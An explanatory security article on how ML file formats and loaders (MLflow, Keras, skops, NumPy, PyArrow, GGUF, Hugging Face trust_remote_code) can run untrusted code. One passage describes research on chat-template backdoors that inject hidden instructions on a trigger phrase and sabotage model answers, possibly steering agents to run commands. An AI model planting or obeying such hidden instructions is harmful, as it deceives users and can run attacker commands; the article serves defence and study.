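MLflow is a platform for tracking experiments and sharing models. It saves each model as a folder, and the contents depend on the library that created the model. HiddenLayer's *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2024) covers ten CVEs, from CVE-2024-37052 to CVE-2024-37061, most of which concern pickles in these folders.

Users can't easily tell which folders contain a pickle. MLflow saved some models from LightGBM, a decision-tree library, in LightGBM's own file format, but used cloudpickle for those built through LightGBM's scikit-learn interface. When loading a TensorFlow model, MLflow also unpickled an extra file of custom objects if the folder contained one. Someone who could add that file to the folder could therefore run code on the machine of the next user who loaded the model, even if every other file was genuine.

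HiddenLayer first contacted MLflow's maintainers on 20 December 2023. They acknowledged the report on 27 February 2024, after HiddenLayer had followed up several times by email and LinkedIn. HiddenLayer published on 4 June.

MLflow has since changed more than Cleanlab or ydata-profiling. According to its guide to pickle-free models, MLflow now saves scikit-learn models by default with skops, a library that avoids pickle and rejects untrusted types. Users can also block certain artifacts that could run code by turning off `MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION`.

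The change is incomplete. Saved SHAP explainers, which help people understand a model's predictions, still use pickle, and according to the guide, users should load them only from trusted sources. MLflow's reference page for automatic logging lists cloudpickle as the default for scikit-learn models, so a team should check which format its own version uses.

An earlier MLflow setting for blocking pickle also had a gap. SecureLayer7's *mlflow statsmodels flavor MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION bypass RCE* explains that the loader for one type of model never checked the setting, and that MLflow later added the check. This is a common risk when each type of model has its own load function, because developers have to remember to add the same protection to every one.

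#### LangChain

LangChain is a library for building applications around language models. These applications often need to find passages relevant to a user's question, and they can do this with FAISS, a library that searches for similar lists of numbers. LangChain can save a FAISS index together with the texts it refers to, so an application doesn't have to process the documents again each time it starts.

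LangChain used pickle to save these indexes. In versions before 0.2.4, the function that rebuilt an index from bytes had no protection against a malicious pickle, according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-5998* (2024). Miggo's *CVE-2024-5998* (2024) reports that the fix added a parameter that users must set before the function will load the pickle.

The databases list 0.2.4 as the patched version. The fix made the user's choice explicit, but the pickle can still run code once the user agrees.

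#### Snorkel, and the differences in scores

New CVEs with this pattern were still appearing in 2026. One affects Snorkel, a library for labeling training data with rules instead of by hand. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31223* (2026), published in May, reports that one of Snorkel's load functions passes the user's file straight to `pickle.load`. The entry covers all versions up to 0.10.0 and gives no fix.

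Nearly all these entries describe a function that unpickles data without checking it, but their severity scores differ widely. Cybersecurity Help's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in Cleanlab* even gives the Datalab flaw a different score from the official record, because it classifies the attack as coming over a network. The LangChain score below is the original, which OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5998* (2024) preserves.

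| Flaw and scorer | Attack vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Datalab, official record | Local | 7.8 |
| Datalab, Cybersecurity Help | Network | 8.1 |
| Datalab, OSV, using CVSS version 4 | Network | 8.6 |
| ydata-profiling | Local | 7.8 |
| MLflow, each of the ten CVEs | Network | 8.8 |
| Snorkel | Network | 8.8 |
| LangChain | Physical | 5.2 |

The Snorkel and official Datalab entries have the same ratings except for attack vector, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores of 8.8 and 7.8. Treating MLflow as a network case makes some sense, since users often fetch its models from a shared server. It is harder to see why Snorkel, which loads a file from a path, should be rated differently from Datalab.

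"Physical" normally means that the attacker has to touch the victim's machine, which is an odd label for a hostile index that someone could send over the internet. LangChain's scorer also assumed less damage. A team that handles vulnerabilities in order of score would leave LangChain until last, but the scores mostly reflect the scorers' choices and are a poor guide to which of these files is most dangerous to load.

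### A flaw in the tool or a mistake by the user?

Whether Datalab has a flaw at all is open to argument. Nobody needs to dispute what the code does to hold that the responsibility lies with the user. The argument for this view has three steps:

1. Python's documentation warns people not to unpickle data they don't trust.
2. `Datalab.load` unpickles a file.
3. Anyone who loads a stranger's folder has therefore ignored a published warning.

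The first two steps are true, but the conclusion holds only if the user knows about both. The warning in the Python documentation is for programmers who use the `pickle` module, who in this case are Cleanlab's developers. The user calls `Datalab.load` with the name of a folder, and the word "pickle" appears in neither the call nor its reference page. An experienced Python user might notice the `.pkl` ending and understand the risk, but someone who follows the instructions without looking inside the folder would have no reason to think of it.

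The argument also concerns strangers, and a folder from a trusted colleague can be dangerous if someone else has changed it.

A better argument for this side is that Cleanlab may never have meant people to exchange these folders. Its documentation describes reopening a saved Datalab but doesn't suggest sending it to anyone. It also doesn't guarantee that future versions will be able to open it, which would be a strange limitation for a format intended for sharing. This argument is weaker for ydata-profiling, where people use saved reports to share results, and barely works for MLflow, which exists partly to share models. Even for Datalab, though, developers could foresee that colleagues would want to share an audit.

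No library can make an arbitrary pickle safe to load, which is a fair defense of Datalab, but a library can warn its users. The *Security disclosure* for XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, says its maintainers consider it impractical to check a supplied model file for every possible problem. It advises users to test a model in an isolated environment before loading it anywhere critical. Cleanlab's reference page gives no such warning.

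The opposing argument puts the responsibility on the tool:

1. Datalab presents the folder as saved results.
2. Neither the load function nor its documentation warns that loading can run a program.
3. Users therefore can't be expected to know about the danger.

The documentation supports the first two steps. Its cautions about saving and loading cover overwriting existing files, opening folders in later versions and remembering to save the dataset, but not security.

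The third step is a claim about what users know, and HiddenLayer's advisory includes no evidence for it. Many people in machine learning have used pickle and may guess that a tool like this relies on it. Still, a warning is easy to add and is useful even if only some users need it.

The CVE doesn't settle whether Datalab's behaviour is a vulnerability. HiddenLayer, which is authorised to issue CVE numbers, issued this one itself, and it has an interest in such findings because it sells security products. GitHub and Snyk also list the flaw, but their entries largely repeat HiddenLayer's description. All three classify it as "deserialization of untrusted data", a standard category for programs that rebuild objects from untrusted data without checking it well enough. Datalab fits this category if a saved folder counts as untrusted data. Someone who thinks users should load only their own folders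 would disagree that it does.

One of the MLflow entries, CVE-2024-37061, is a weak example of a flaw. It concerns MLflow projects, which are folders with a settings file that specifies a command to run. If a user runs a hostile project, MLflow runs the hostile command, but that is what the user asked for, and it is difficult to see how MLflow could block hostile commands without removing the feature. The case against Datalab is much stronger because people who load a data audit have not asked to run its author's program.

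On balance, Datalab's interface is flawed because users have no reason to look for the warning and so can't act on it, even though the code does what the developers intended. Cleanlab can't reasonably be expected to make every existing pickle safe, but LangChain's response shows that a smaller change is possible. `Datalab.load` could refuse to open a folder until the user explicitly accepts the risk, and users could still open their old audits.

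## Files that look like plain data but can still trigger code

A tool like Datalab could replace pickle with a format that people think of as data, such as JSON, but whether that helps depends on the program that reads the file. Every loader calls functions, and a hostile file can do little more than supply false values unless its contents can determine which functions are called. In that case the file is a program, even if it looks like plain data in a text editor.

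A few lines of Python are enough to turn JSON into a program:

```python
import importlib
import json

text = '{"module": "builtins", "name": "print", "args": ["hello from the JSON"]}'

spec = json.loads(text)                   # builds a dictionary
module = importlib.import_module(spec["module"])
function = getattr(module, spec["name"])
function(*spec["args"])                   # the greeting appears here
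```

The call to `json.loads` is harmless and returns a dictionary with three entries. The next three lines look up a function by name and call it, as GLOBAL and REDUCE do in a pickle, so anyone who edits the JSON text can make them call a different function.

A *data-only format* can express values such as numbers, text and tables, but not function calls. JSON is data-only if the loader just calls `json.loads`, but not if it then runs the lines above. Few programmers would write code as bare as those lines, but a loader that rebuilds whole models from JSON has to do something similar.

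### JSON in Keras and skops files

The recommended Keras format, `.keras`, is a ZIP archive. Its main file, `config.json`, describes each layer of the model (a stage in its calculation). To rebuild a layer, Keras reads the names of a class and its module from the JSON and imports the class. A Lambda layer can wrap any Python expression, which Keras saves as compiled code. The `safe_mode` setting, on by default, is supposed to block such code.

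The skops library saves scikit-learn models in a similar archive. Before loading one, a user calls `get_untrusted_types()`, reviews the unfamiliar types it lists, and passes the acceptable ones to the load function.

Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of both libraries and found six ways to run arbitrary code through them:

| Where the flaw was | What the loader failed to check | Fix |
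|---|---|---|
| Keras, `config.json` (CVE-2025-1550) | Whether the named object was a layer at all | Keras 3.9 imports only from a short list of modules, mostly its own |
| Keras, Lambda layers (CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906) | Whether functions inside the permitted modules were safe to call | Keras accepts only types made for saving, and refuses several internal functions |
| Keras, older HDF5 files (CVE-2025-9905) | Anything, because it ignored `safe_mode=True` | Keras 3.11.3 applies the same limits to older files |
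| skops, access to methods (CVE-2025-54413) | Whether the type named in the file matched the real object, and which attribute the file asked for | skops 0.12.0 compares the names and shows the attribute to the user |
| skops, operator functions (CVE-2025-54412) | Whether the name it validated was the function it would call | skops 0.12.0 requires the correct module name |
| skops, model cards (CVE-2025-54886) | Whether the user accepted pickle | skops 0.13.0 refuses pickle unless the user allows it |

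The first Keras flaw needed no Lambda layer because the JSON could name almost any function on the recipient's computer. Keras 3.9 closed that route with an allowlist of modules, but attackers could still misuse some of Keras's own functions, including one that switched safe mode off during loading. The HDF5 flaw was easy to exploit because Keras never passed the `safe_mode` setting to the code that loads older files. Keras gave no warning, so users who had asked for safe mode had no reason to suspect that the setting was being ignored. The people Digregorio and colleagues surveyed had a good deal of confidence in safe mode because of its name.

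Google's security team, which takes vulnerability reports for Keras, declined to fix the HDF5 flaw. It said it no longer treated `safe_mode` as a security boundary, and added, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." The Keras developers fixed the flaw anyway. The two positions are compatible, because the fix closed one known route and Google's remark concerned the likelihood of others. The same mechanism had by then needed two rounds of repairs, so Google's pessimism about it seems justified.

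Some model loaders don't need to import classes named in the file. XGBoost also saves models as JSON, but the library itself supplies the structure of a decision-tree model, and the file fills in the details. Keras needs to be able to import named classes because its users invent new kinds of layer.

In two of the skops flaws, the loader checked one thing and used another. With the operator functions, the user could see a name that seemed to belong to scikit-learn while skops prepared to call a different function that shared the last part of that name. Reviewing the list of names carefully would not have helped, because the list was wrong. The model-card flaw was simpler. To write a model card, which is a page describing a model, skops loads the model. If the file wasn't a ZIP archive, skops opened it with joblib, which uses pickle. It checked the file's contents and ignored the extension,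 so a file called `model.skops` could be an ordinary pickle.

The current skops documentation describes the loader as ready for production use and advises people to load files only from sources they trust, both of which are reasonable. The library exposes far less than pickle, partly because it can't save custom functions, and its developers have removed an option that let users trust every type at once. But a team that relies on MLflow's skops default should check that it has skops 0.13.0 or later.

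Fixes like these help only the people who install them. Digregorio and colleagues looked at Keras downloads in the three weeks after version 3.9.0 came out in March 2025. The new version had the most downloads, but the next two, 2.15.0 with 1.1 million and 2.13.1 with 900,000, dated from 2023. Automated systems also download packages, so these figures don't show how many people use each version, but they do suggest that old versions stay in use for years.

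### Arrays of objects in NumPy files

Keras had another weakness that never received a CVE. It can store weights in `.npz` files, which are archives of NumPy arrays, and until January 2025 it opened them with `allow_pickle=True`. Someone had reported this through a bug-bounty site in February 2024, apparently without success.

An ordinary `.npy` file starts with a short text header that gives the type of number and the shape of the array, followed by the numbers as raw bytes. That layout can't hold arbitrary Python objects, so object arrays need a pickle. People can create object arrays without thinking about it. For example, a column of photo tags could easily become one if one photo has two tags and the next has five.

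Before version 1.16.3, `numpy.load` unpickled object arrays by default. That default changed because of CVE-2019-6446, according to NumPy's release notes. Tenable's *CVE-2019-6446* records an objection to calling this a vulnerability, on the grounds that loading such arrays from trusted sources is a legitimate use.

According to the NumPy documentation, `numpy.load` with `allow_pickle=True` can also open a file that is simply a pickle, with no array format around it. The setting also removes the function's limit on header size, on the reasoning that the user has declared the file trusted.

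By default, NumPy raises an error when loading an object array. Passing `allow_pickle=True` is the quickest way to avoid the error, which is fine for a file the user recently saved but risky for one from a shared drive. A library can also pass this setting itself, as Keras did, so the user never sees the error or gets to choose.

### Type definitions in Arrow and Parquet files

Apache Arrow is a project for storing and exchanging tables, and Parquet is a compressed table format that many people use for datasets. Both are usually described as data formats, and PyArrow is a Python library that reads them. In November 2023, Pitrou (2023), in *CVE-2023-47248*, announced that PyArrow versions 0.14.0 to 14.0.0 could run arbitrary code when they read a malicious Arrow, Feather or Parquet file. (Feather is a file format based on Arrow.)

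Arrow files could trigger code through their column types. Arrow lets programmers define *extension types*, which add meaning to a standard type. A "location" type, for example, might consist of two numbers. The file records the type's name and parameters, and the reading program calls a function to rebuild the type from them. For types defined in Python, PyArrow offered a class called `PyExtensionType`. Apache Arrow's *pyarrow.PyExtensionType* explains that this class was based on pickle. A program has to know a column's type before it can interpret the values, so harmful code in the pickle could run before the user saw any rows.

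The PyPI page for *pyarrow_hotfix*, a small package that blocks this route in old versions of PyArrow, includes a harmless demonstration. The type description in its example file contains a pickle of ten instructions. They import `eval`, a Python function that runs an expression given as text, and call it to print "hello world!". With the hotfix active, PyArrow raises an error and lists the instructions instead of running them. The example column's storage type is "null", so the attack works even if the file has no real data.

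PyArrow 14.0.1 fixed the flaw, and later versions dropped the class. Its removal dates to April 2025, according to the commit log that Morph mirrors. A year after the PyArrow announcement, Apache published an advisory for the same problem in versions 4.0.0 to 16.1.0 of the Arrow package for the statistics language R.

According to Apache's advisories, each flaw affects only one language's package. A Parquet file with a Python payload could therefore run code on the computer of someone who opened it in an old version of PyArrow, but do nothing to a colleague who opened it in Java. Neither could have judged the risk from the file format alone.

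Programs still call functions to rebuild Arrow extension types. Apache Arrow's *Security Considerations* advises programmers to store the types' parameters in a format that is robust against malicious input, such as JSON, and rules out pickle and R's equivalent. JSON is suitable because the program has already registered the function that will read it, and the file supplies only the parameters. According to Apache Arrow's *Introducing a Security Model for Arrow* (2026), Arrow's maintainers had followed such principles informally for years but did not document them until that February.

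### Chat templates in language models

GGUF is a popular single-file format for language models compressed to run on ordinary computers. Besides the weights, a GGUF file usually contains a *chat template*, a small program that converts a conversation into the single sequence of text that the model reads. The template marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins, using markers that differ between model families.

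Most templates are written in Jinja2, which generates text using conditions, loops and a few string operations. The software that runs the model applies the template before every reply. Düzgün points out that models in Safetensors and PyTorch formats have the same kind of template as GGUF models, but in a separate file.

Besides formatting, a chat template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window, and it can be written to add them only when the user's message contains a certain phrase. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested altered templates on eighteen models from seven families without changing any weights. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger phrase was present, and they measured no loss when it was absent. The models were following instructions in a privileged position, as their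 makers had trained them to do. Models that followed instructions more faithfully were also easier to attack, although the experiments don't establish that one caused the other.

The template changes the text that the model responds to, which is not arbitrary code execution in the sense used so far. But when the model controls an agent that can run commands, a hidden instruction can lead to a command being run on the user's machine, as it could with the malicious GGUF models found on Hugging Face in November 2026.

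A template can also run code directly if the software applies it without a sandbox. By default, the Python library Jinja2 lets templates reach parts of Python that have nothing to do with text. The package llama-cpp-python, which runs GGUF models from Python, used Jinja2 without a sandbox until CVE-2024-34359 was disclosed in May 2024.

Two years later, the same mistake turned up in SGLang, which serves models to many users at once. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published the flaw as CVE-2026-5760 in April 2026. The attacker's code ran when a request reached a particular SGLang function, so a server could load the model normally and run the code later. CERT/CC got no response from the maintainers, but Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which suggests that the maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

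A sandbox stops attacks of this kind. Some programs also apply templates with a restricted engine that doesn't use Python. Neither measure stops a template that only adds instructions, because templates are meant to add text. A recipient can easily extract the template and compare it with the one from the model's original publisher, but Fogel and colleagues note that many organisations change templates for good reasons, and these changes would set off false alarms.

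The 2024 survey of formats by Zhao and colleagues nevertheless lists GGUF as not vulnerable to code injection, "as of current knowledge". They reasoned that GGUF and ONNX, a format for exchanging models between frameworks, allow only predefined operations and can't instantiate arbitrary objects. That reasoning is sound for the weights and the model description, but they overlooked the template, which is a program inside the same file. The llama-cpp-python flaw was already public when they counted the hubs' contents that July.

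The paper's classification of GGUF as secure is right on the narrow question it was meant to answer, which is whether the format lets a file run code on the machine during loading. GGUF doesn't require any program to give its templates access to Python, so the fault was in llama-cpp-python, not the format. But a user who reads "secure" in a table will probably take it to cover the whole file. The paper's entry for NumPy's formats has a similar gap. It classes `.npy` and `.npz` as secure and mentions buffer overflows, but omits the warning about object arrays that NumPy's own documentation gives.

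### What plain formats can and cannot express

Some formats do pass the test, mostly because they can express so little.

| Format | What it can express | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| CSV | Rows and columns of text | Column types, nested values, links between objects |
| `.npy` without pickle | One array, with its number type and shape | Any Python object that isn't a plain value |
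| Safetensors | Many named arrays, plus short text notes | The structure of the model and the code that runs it |

A Safetensors file begins with a header that gives each array's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The header is JSON, the same notation that caused problems in Keras, but the Safetensors loader treats the names only as labels and never imports anything because of them. It also rejects a file whose arrays don't fill it exactly, as Düzgün notes, so nobody can append a program after the last array. GGUF loaders ignore such extra bytes, which makes them a convenient place to hide a payload, although the payload does nothing until something else extracts and runs it.

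A library like pandas can load a CSV file safely because it reads the cells as values. Spreadsheet programs, however, may treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. A Python script can also run code from a CSV file if a column holds lists as text and the script converts them with `eval`, which will run any expression that someone has put in the column.

ONNX and similar formats fall between these formats and pickle. They describe a calculation using a fixed set of operations. An ONNX file can combine the permitted operations in any order but can't normally add new ones, although users can extend the set with outside libraries. According to the scikit-learn documentation, ONNX is the most secure way to store a model, but it doesn't preserve the original Python object.

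Limiting a file to a fixed set of operations is safe only if every operation in the set is harmless with any arguments the file gives it. TensorFlow's SavedModel format also stores a graph of operations and doesn't use pickle, but researchers have shown that some TensorFlow operations can read files or send messages over the network while the model runs. TensorFlow's developers describe loading untrusted models as insecure.

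### Designed behaviour and ordinary bugs

Even programs that parse data-only formats can have bugs. Arrow files, for example, contain numbers called offsets that mark where each piece of text starts and ends. A program that uses an incorrect offset without checking it may read memory outside the file's data, and then crash or expose confidential information.

CVE-2026-25087 is a memory bug in versions 15.0.0 to 23.0.0 of Arrow's C++ library. While reading a file, the library could, under certain conditions, write to memory it had already released. Apache considers random crashes the most likely result. The affected feature was off by default and unavailable from Python, and version 23.0.1 fixed the bug.

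That fix took nothing away from users, since nobody wants a library to write to released memory. But removing pickle from NumPy files would take away object arrays, and removing named classes from Keras files would take away custom layers. Upgrading is therefore the remedy for a parsing bug, but when a format permits code by design, an upgrade may change the default or add a warning, and the danger returns whenever someone turns the feature back on.

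PyArrow's developers used pickle deliberately, but they surely didn't intend to let a stranger's Parquet file run code on the reader's machine. Keras and skops let files select code by design, and their flaws were errors in the checks around that design. Upgrading is worthwhile, but there are probably more such errors to be found.

Even without a bug, a data-only file can cause problems, though they are much less serious than arbitrary code execution. A small compressed file can expand to fill a computer's memory, and a text file can need far more memory than its size on disk suggests. According to NumPy's security advice, reading untrusted text files or `.npy` files without pickle is generally safe, but programs should require the expected shape and number type. Apache Arrow's *Security Considerations* for its C++ library says that the functions for reading Arrow and Parquet files may return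 invalid data because full validation is slow, so programs should validate untrusted data before using it.

### Data-only files in a mixed folder

In the photo audit, loading `datalab.pkl` can still run code, even though the audit also includes CSV tables. Reading only the issues table with pandas avoids loading the pickle, but someone may still have altered the table's scores.

Model repositories need the same care. A repository might contain weights in Safetensors, an older pickle copy, a chat template and a Python file that defines an unusual model. A badge or file name that mentions Safetensors describes only the Safetensors weights. The library, its version and the user's settings determine which files the load call opens. A loader may also go by a file's contents rather than its name, as the skops model cards showed.

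Weights are also of little use without the code that defines the model. Digregorio and colleagues point out that weights-only formats shift the security risk to that code. The user is much safer if the code is part of a well-known library, but if it comes from the same stranger as the weights, the user is still running a stranger's program.

Converting an old pickle to a safer format can also trigger code hidden in it. The `skops convert` command, for example, has to load the pickle to find out what to save, so any payload will run on the machine doing the conversion, even if the new file is harmless. The skops documentation tells people to use the command only on files they absolutely trust.

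## Asking the user first: remote-code flags and trusted folders

Some models can't run without their own code. If researchers invent a new way for a language model to keep track of word order, they have to publish the Python code for it along with the weights, because no standard library includes it yet. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that everyone who wanted to use the model would otherwise have to rewrite that part by hand.

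For such models, several libraries run code that came with an artifact only after the user agrees. The user agrees through a setting called a *remote-code flag*. The best known is `trust_remote_code` in Hugging Face's libraries, and PyTorch Hub has a similar one called `trust_repo`.

### How a configuration file brings in code

Transformers is Hugging Face's main library for loading language models. Each model repository contains a file called `config.json`, which describes the model. For an unusual model, part of it might look like this:

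```json
{
  "model_type": "photo-tagger",
  "auto_map": {"AutoModel": "modeling_tagger.PhotoTagger"}
}
```

The last entry points the library to a class called `PhotoTagger` in `modeling_tagger.py`, a file in the same repository. If the user has passed `trust_remote_code=True`, the library downloads that file and imports it. Importing a Python file runs its top-level code, so a payload there would run before the library created the model. None of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied fully isolates custom code during loading.

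With the flag off, loading should stop. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio, raises an error. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reproduces the message, which includes the Python file's name, a link to it and an instruction to pass `trust_remote_code=True` if the user wants the code to run.

The flag covers only Python files, not payloads in pickles, so a user who leaves it off still needs other protection against pickled weights.

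### Dataset loading scripts

Hugging Face tried asking users for consent before running dataset code, then abandoned that approach. Its `datasets` library used to support loading scripts, Python files that prepared data in unusual formats. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the library ran these scripts by default whenever someone called `load_dataset`.

That description was already going out of date. Hugging Face had added a `trust_remote_code` setting to the library in late 2023, and from mid-2024 users had to turn it on before a script would run. In August 2024 the developers were still adjusting the error messages for people who left it off (severo, 2024, *don't mention the script if trust_remote_code=False*). Version 4.0.0 removed both loading scripts and the setting in July 2025.

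The release notes list the removal as a breaking change but don't give a reason. The closest explanation is about the dataset viewer, which shows previews on the Hugging Face website. In the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, a reply that appears to come from Hugging Face staff says they had turned the viewer off for datasets with scripts because some people were abusing it. Security was probably a reason for the later removal too, but that is an inference. The viewer also shows why consent is difficult for a company that has to load everyone's files, since Hugging Face couldn't read each script before running it and so stopped running them.

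The removal broke some datasets. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc reported that GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, no longer loaded. The error message included advice to ask the dataset's author to convert it to a standard format such as Parquet, but someone replied on GAIA's page that nobody had time yet. Another user got the same kind of error while following one of Hugging Face's tutorials.

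In the forum thread *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, one user suggested getting around the change by installing a version of the library older than 4.0.0. This makes the dataset load, but it also restores support for dataset scripts.

Hugging Face could remove scripts from datasets because a publisher can usually run the script once and upload the resulting table. A model with a new design needs its code every time someone uses it, so `trust_remote_code` is still available for models.

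### Flaws in the check

A flag protects users only if the library checks it before running any code from the artifact. In 2026, researchers published six flaws in how Diffusers and Transformers did this:

| Flaw | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusers, CVE-2026-44513 | Some ways of loading a model skipped the check or applied it to the wrong repository | 0.38.0 |
| Diffusers, CVE-2026-44827 | Two parts of the library used different rules to find custom code | 0.38.0 |
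| Diffusers, CVE-2026-45804 | The repository could change between the check and the download | 0.38.0 |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-4372 | A configuration file could make the library import code without checking the flag | 5.3.0 |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-5241 | A setting in the model's configuration replaced the user's | 5.5.0 |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-80047 | The library saved a Python file before asking, but didn't run it | No fix when published on 1 September |

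#### Diffusers

The Diffusers flaws got wide attention in late July through reports such as *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026). By then the fixed version had been out for about three months. Zaban and Shani had reported two of the flaws in March, and a GitHub user called Vancir reported the variants grouped under CVE-2026-44513.

All of them arose because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. According to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), the check was inside the function that downloads a repository. If the model was already on disk, the library downloaded nothing and so skipped the check. Python code in a folder from a colleague's shared drive could therefore run even with the flag off.

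The timing flaw was harder to exploit. Diffusers fetched the configuration file, checked it, and then fetched the rest of the repository in a separate request. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds in which an attacker could change the contents. An attacker couldn't reliably target a specific person this way, but one who controlled a popular repository might compromise a few of the people who downloaded it.

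Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the function that loads custom Python files from any source. Code paths that call this function don't need their own checks, which avoids the kind of gap MLflow had in its pickle setting.

#### Transformers

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, published in June, describes the most serious of the Transformers flaws. Transformers copied nearly every entry in `config.json` into its own settings, including a private one that specified a *kernel*, a small component that speeds up part of the model. If that setting named a repository, the library downloaded the kernel from it and imported the kernel without checking `trust_remote_code`.

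The attack worked only if the victim had also installed an optional package called `kernels`. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the affected Transformers versions over roughly six months, but only about 1.7 million of `kernels`. The `kernels` figure is the better guide to how many installations were exposed, though both figures measure downloads rather than people.

Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code to version 4.56.0, but OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security gives more evidence for its range, but the practical advice in either case is to upgrade to 5.3.0 or later.

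Hugging Face released the fix within ten days of the report. The library no longer accepts the dangerous setting from a configuration file, and it now requires `trust_remote_code=True` for kernels from outside an official Hugging Face collection. The CVE didn't appear until 81 days after the fix. Until then, the only public notice was a brief mention in the release notes, with no severity rating or indication that the flag had failed. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

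GCVE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a simpler flaw, which affected LightGlue, a type of model that matches points between two images. When a user loaded a LightGlue model with `trust_remote_code=False`, the library ignored that setting for a nested part of the model and used the value in the model's own configuration file instead. An attacker could therefore set the flag to `True` in that file and override the user's refusal for that part.

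CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder problem. A model repository can include a Python file that changes how the model generates text. Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 saved this file to the user's disk before asking for permission to run it. If the user refused, the code didn't run, but the file stayed on the disk.

In this case the flag did prevent execution, so the flaw is much less serious than the other two. CERT/CC is concerned that the library might later run the leftover file while loading a model that the user does trust, but it doesn't report that this has happened. It recommends checking or clearing the folder from time to time. Hugging Face had not issued a patch or a statement when CERT/CC published its note.

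### Trusted folders

Programmers face a similar choice when they open a project in a code editor. A project folder can contain settings that start programs, such as a task that prepares the code as soon as the folder opens. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's editor, therefore asks users whether they trust the people who wrote the files in a new folder. Users who decline can still read the files in Restricted Mode, which turns off tasks, debugging and many extensions.

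This means a user who refuses gives up less than with a remote-code flag, where a model that needs custom code won't load. But the protection depends on the editor's defaults. In September 2025, Oasis Security reported that Cursor, an AI code editor based on Visual Studio Code, shipped with the trust feature turned off. A folder with a suitable task could therefore run a command as soon as someone opened it, without a prompt.

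Jupyter, the standard program for notebooks, doesn't run a notebook's code when someone opens it, but the saved outputs can contain web-page code for the browser to run. Jupyter blocks this code unless the user produced the outputs on that machine or has marked the notebook as trusted. A flaw in this filter, CVE-2021-32798, let an untrusted notebook run code when opened. The developers fixed it in versions 5.7.11 and 6.4.1.

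AI coding agents, which read and edit a project on the user's behalf, also take settings from the project folder. Those settings can include commands to run at particular moments. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows a dialog at startup that asks whether the user trusts the folder. According to CVE-2025-59536, versions before 1.0.111 could run code from the project before the user had accepted, so, as in Diffusers, code could run without the user's consent despite the check.

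These tools also differ in what the user's approval covers. Visual Studio Code applies the approval to the whole folder, so if a colleague later adds a harmful task to a trusted project, the editor won't show the prompt again. Jupyter stores a signature calculated from the notebook's contents, so a notebook that someone else has altered is no longer trusted. Jupyter's method is safer for shared files, although it would be tiresome in a project that changes several times a day.

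### How a flag's name affects users

The survey by Digregorio and colleagues gives some idea of how people interpret security settings. Of the 53 people in its results, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI and nine in cybersecurity. On average, they rated their own machine-learning expertise at about 3.5 out of 5.

Each participant saw four short scripts that loaded a shared model. Two used Keras and differed only in whether `safe_mode` was on. The other two used PyTorch and differed in whether `weights_only`, a setting that restricts what the file can build, was on. Participants rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any discomfort.

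| Script | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15.1%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (52.8%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (24.5%) |

The increases in comfort are too large to attribute to chance. Some increase is justified, since both settings block real attacks. But 45 of the 53 participants were not worried about code execution with `safe_mode` on, even though Digregorio and colleagues had found several ways to run code in that mode.

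The eight people who still worried were four of the nine cybersecurity specialists and four of the 44 other participants. The numbers are tiny, but they fit what one would expect if people with less security training relied more on the name.

The two scripts with protection off are better evidence about the effect of names. Both let a hostile file run arbitrary code, yet 44 people worried about this in Keras and only 28 in PyTorch. `safe_mode=False` sounds more like a warning than `weights_only=False`, which sounds like a technical detail. The libraries differ in other ways, so the name may not explain the whole gap. A proper test would use the same library for two groups and change only the setting's name.

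The survey's sample was small, and the same people rated both versions of each script, which may have drawn their attention to the setting. They also rated scripts on a page, and people may act differently when a model they need won't load. Neither setting involves consent to run a repository's Python files, so the results apply to `trust_remote_code` only by analogy.

### What an informed user would have to read

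The argument for remote-code flags is that an informed user can decide whether to run custom code. The flag is off by default, and the code is ordinary Python text, which is much easier to inspect than a pickle. A user who turns the flag on without reading the code has therefore accepted the risk.

Asking the user first works well for most models, because a user who never turns on the remote-code flag can still load nearly everything without reading any code. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. On two other large hubs, OpenCSG and ModelScope, the shares were 3.2% and 4.65%. The share of downloads could well be higher, since the models with custom code include famous ones such as DeepSeek-R1.

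Someone who needs one of the remaining models has to read its code. Siddiq and colleagues collected 128,487 Python files from repositories with custom code on five hubs and traced which ones could run during loading. They found 67,009, an average of about one and a half per repository. Even one or two files can be hard to check, because they often define new kinds of neural network, and few of the people who use a model could explain every line of its code. The tracing may also have missed some files, because Python code can choose what to import while it runs.

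Many repositories are modified copies of a well-known model. A reader who knows the original can compare the two and look only at the changes, which takes much less time. This works only if the reader has checked the original or has good reason to trust it.

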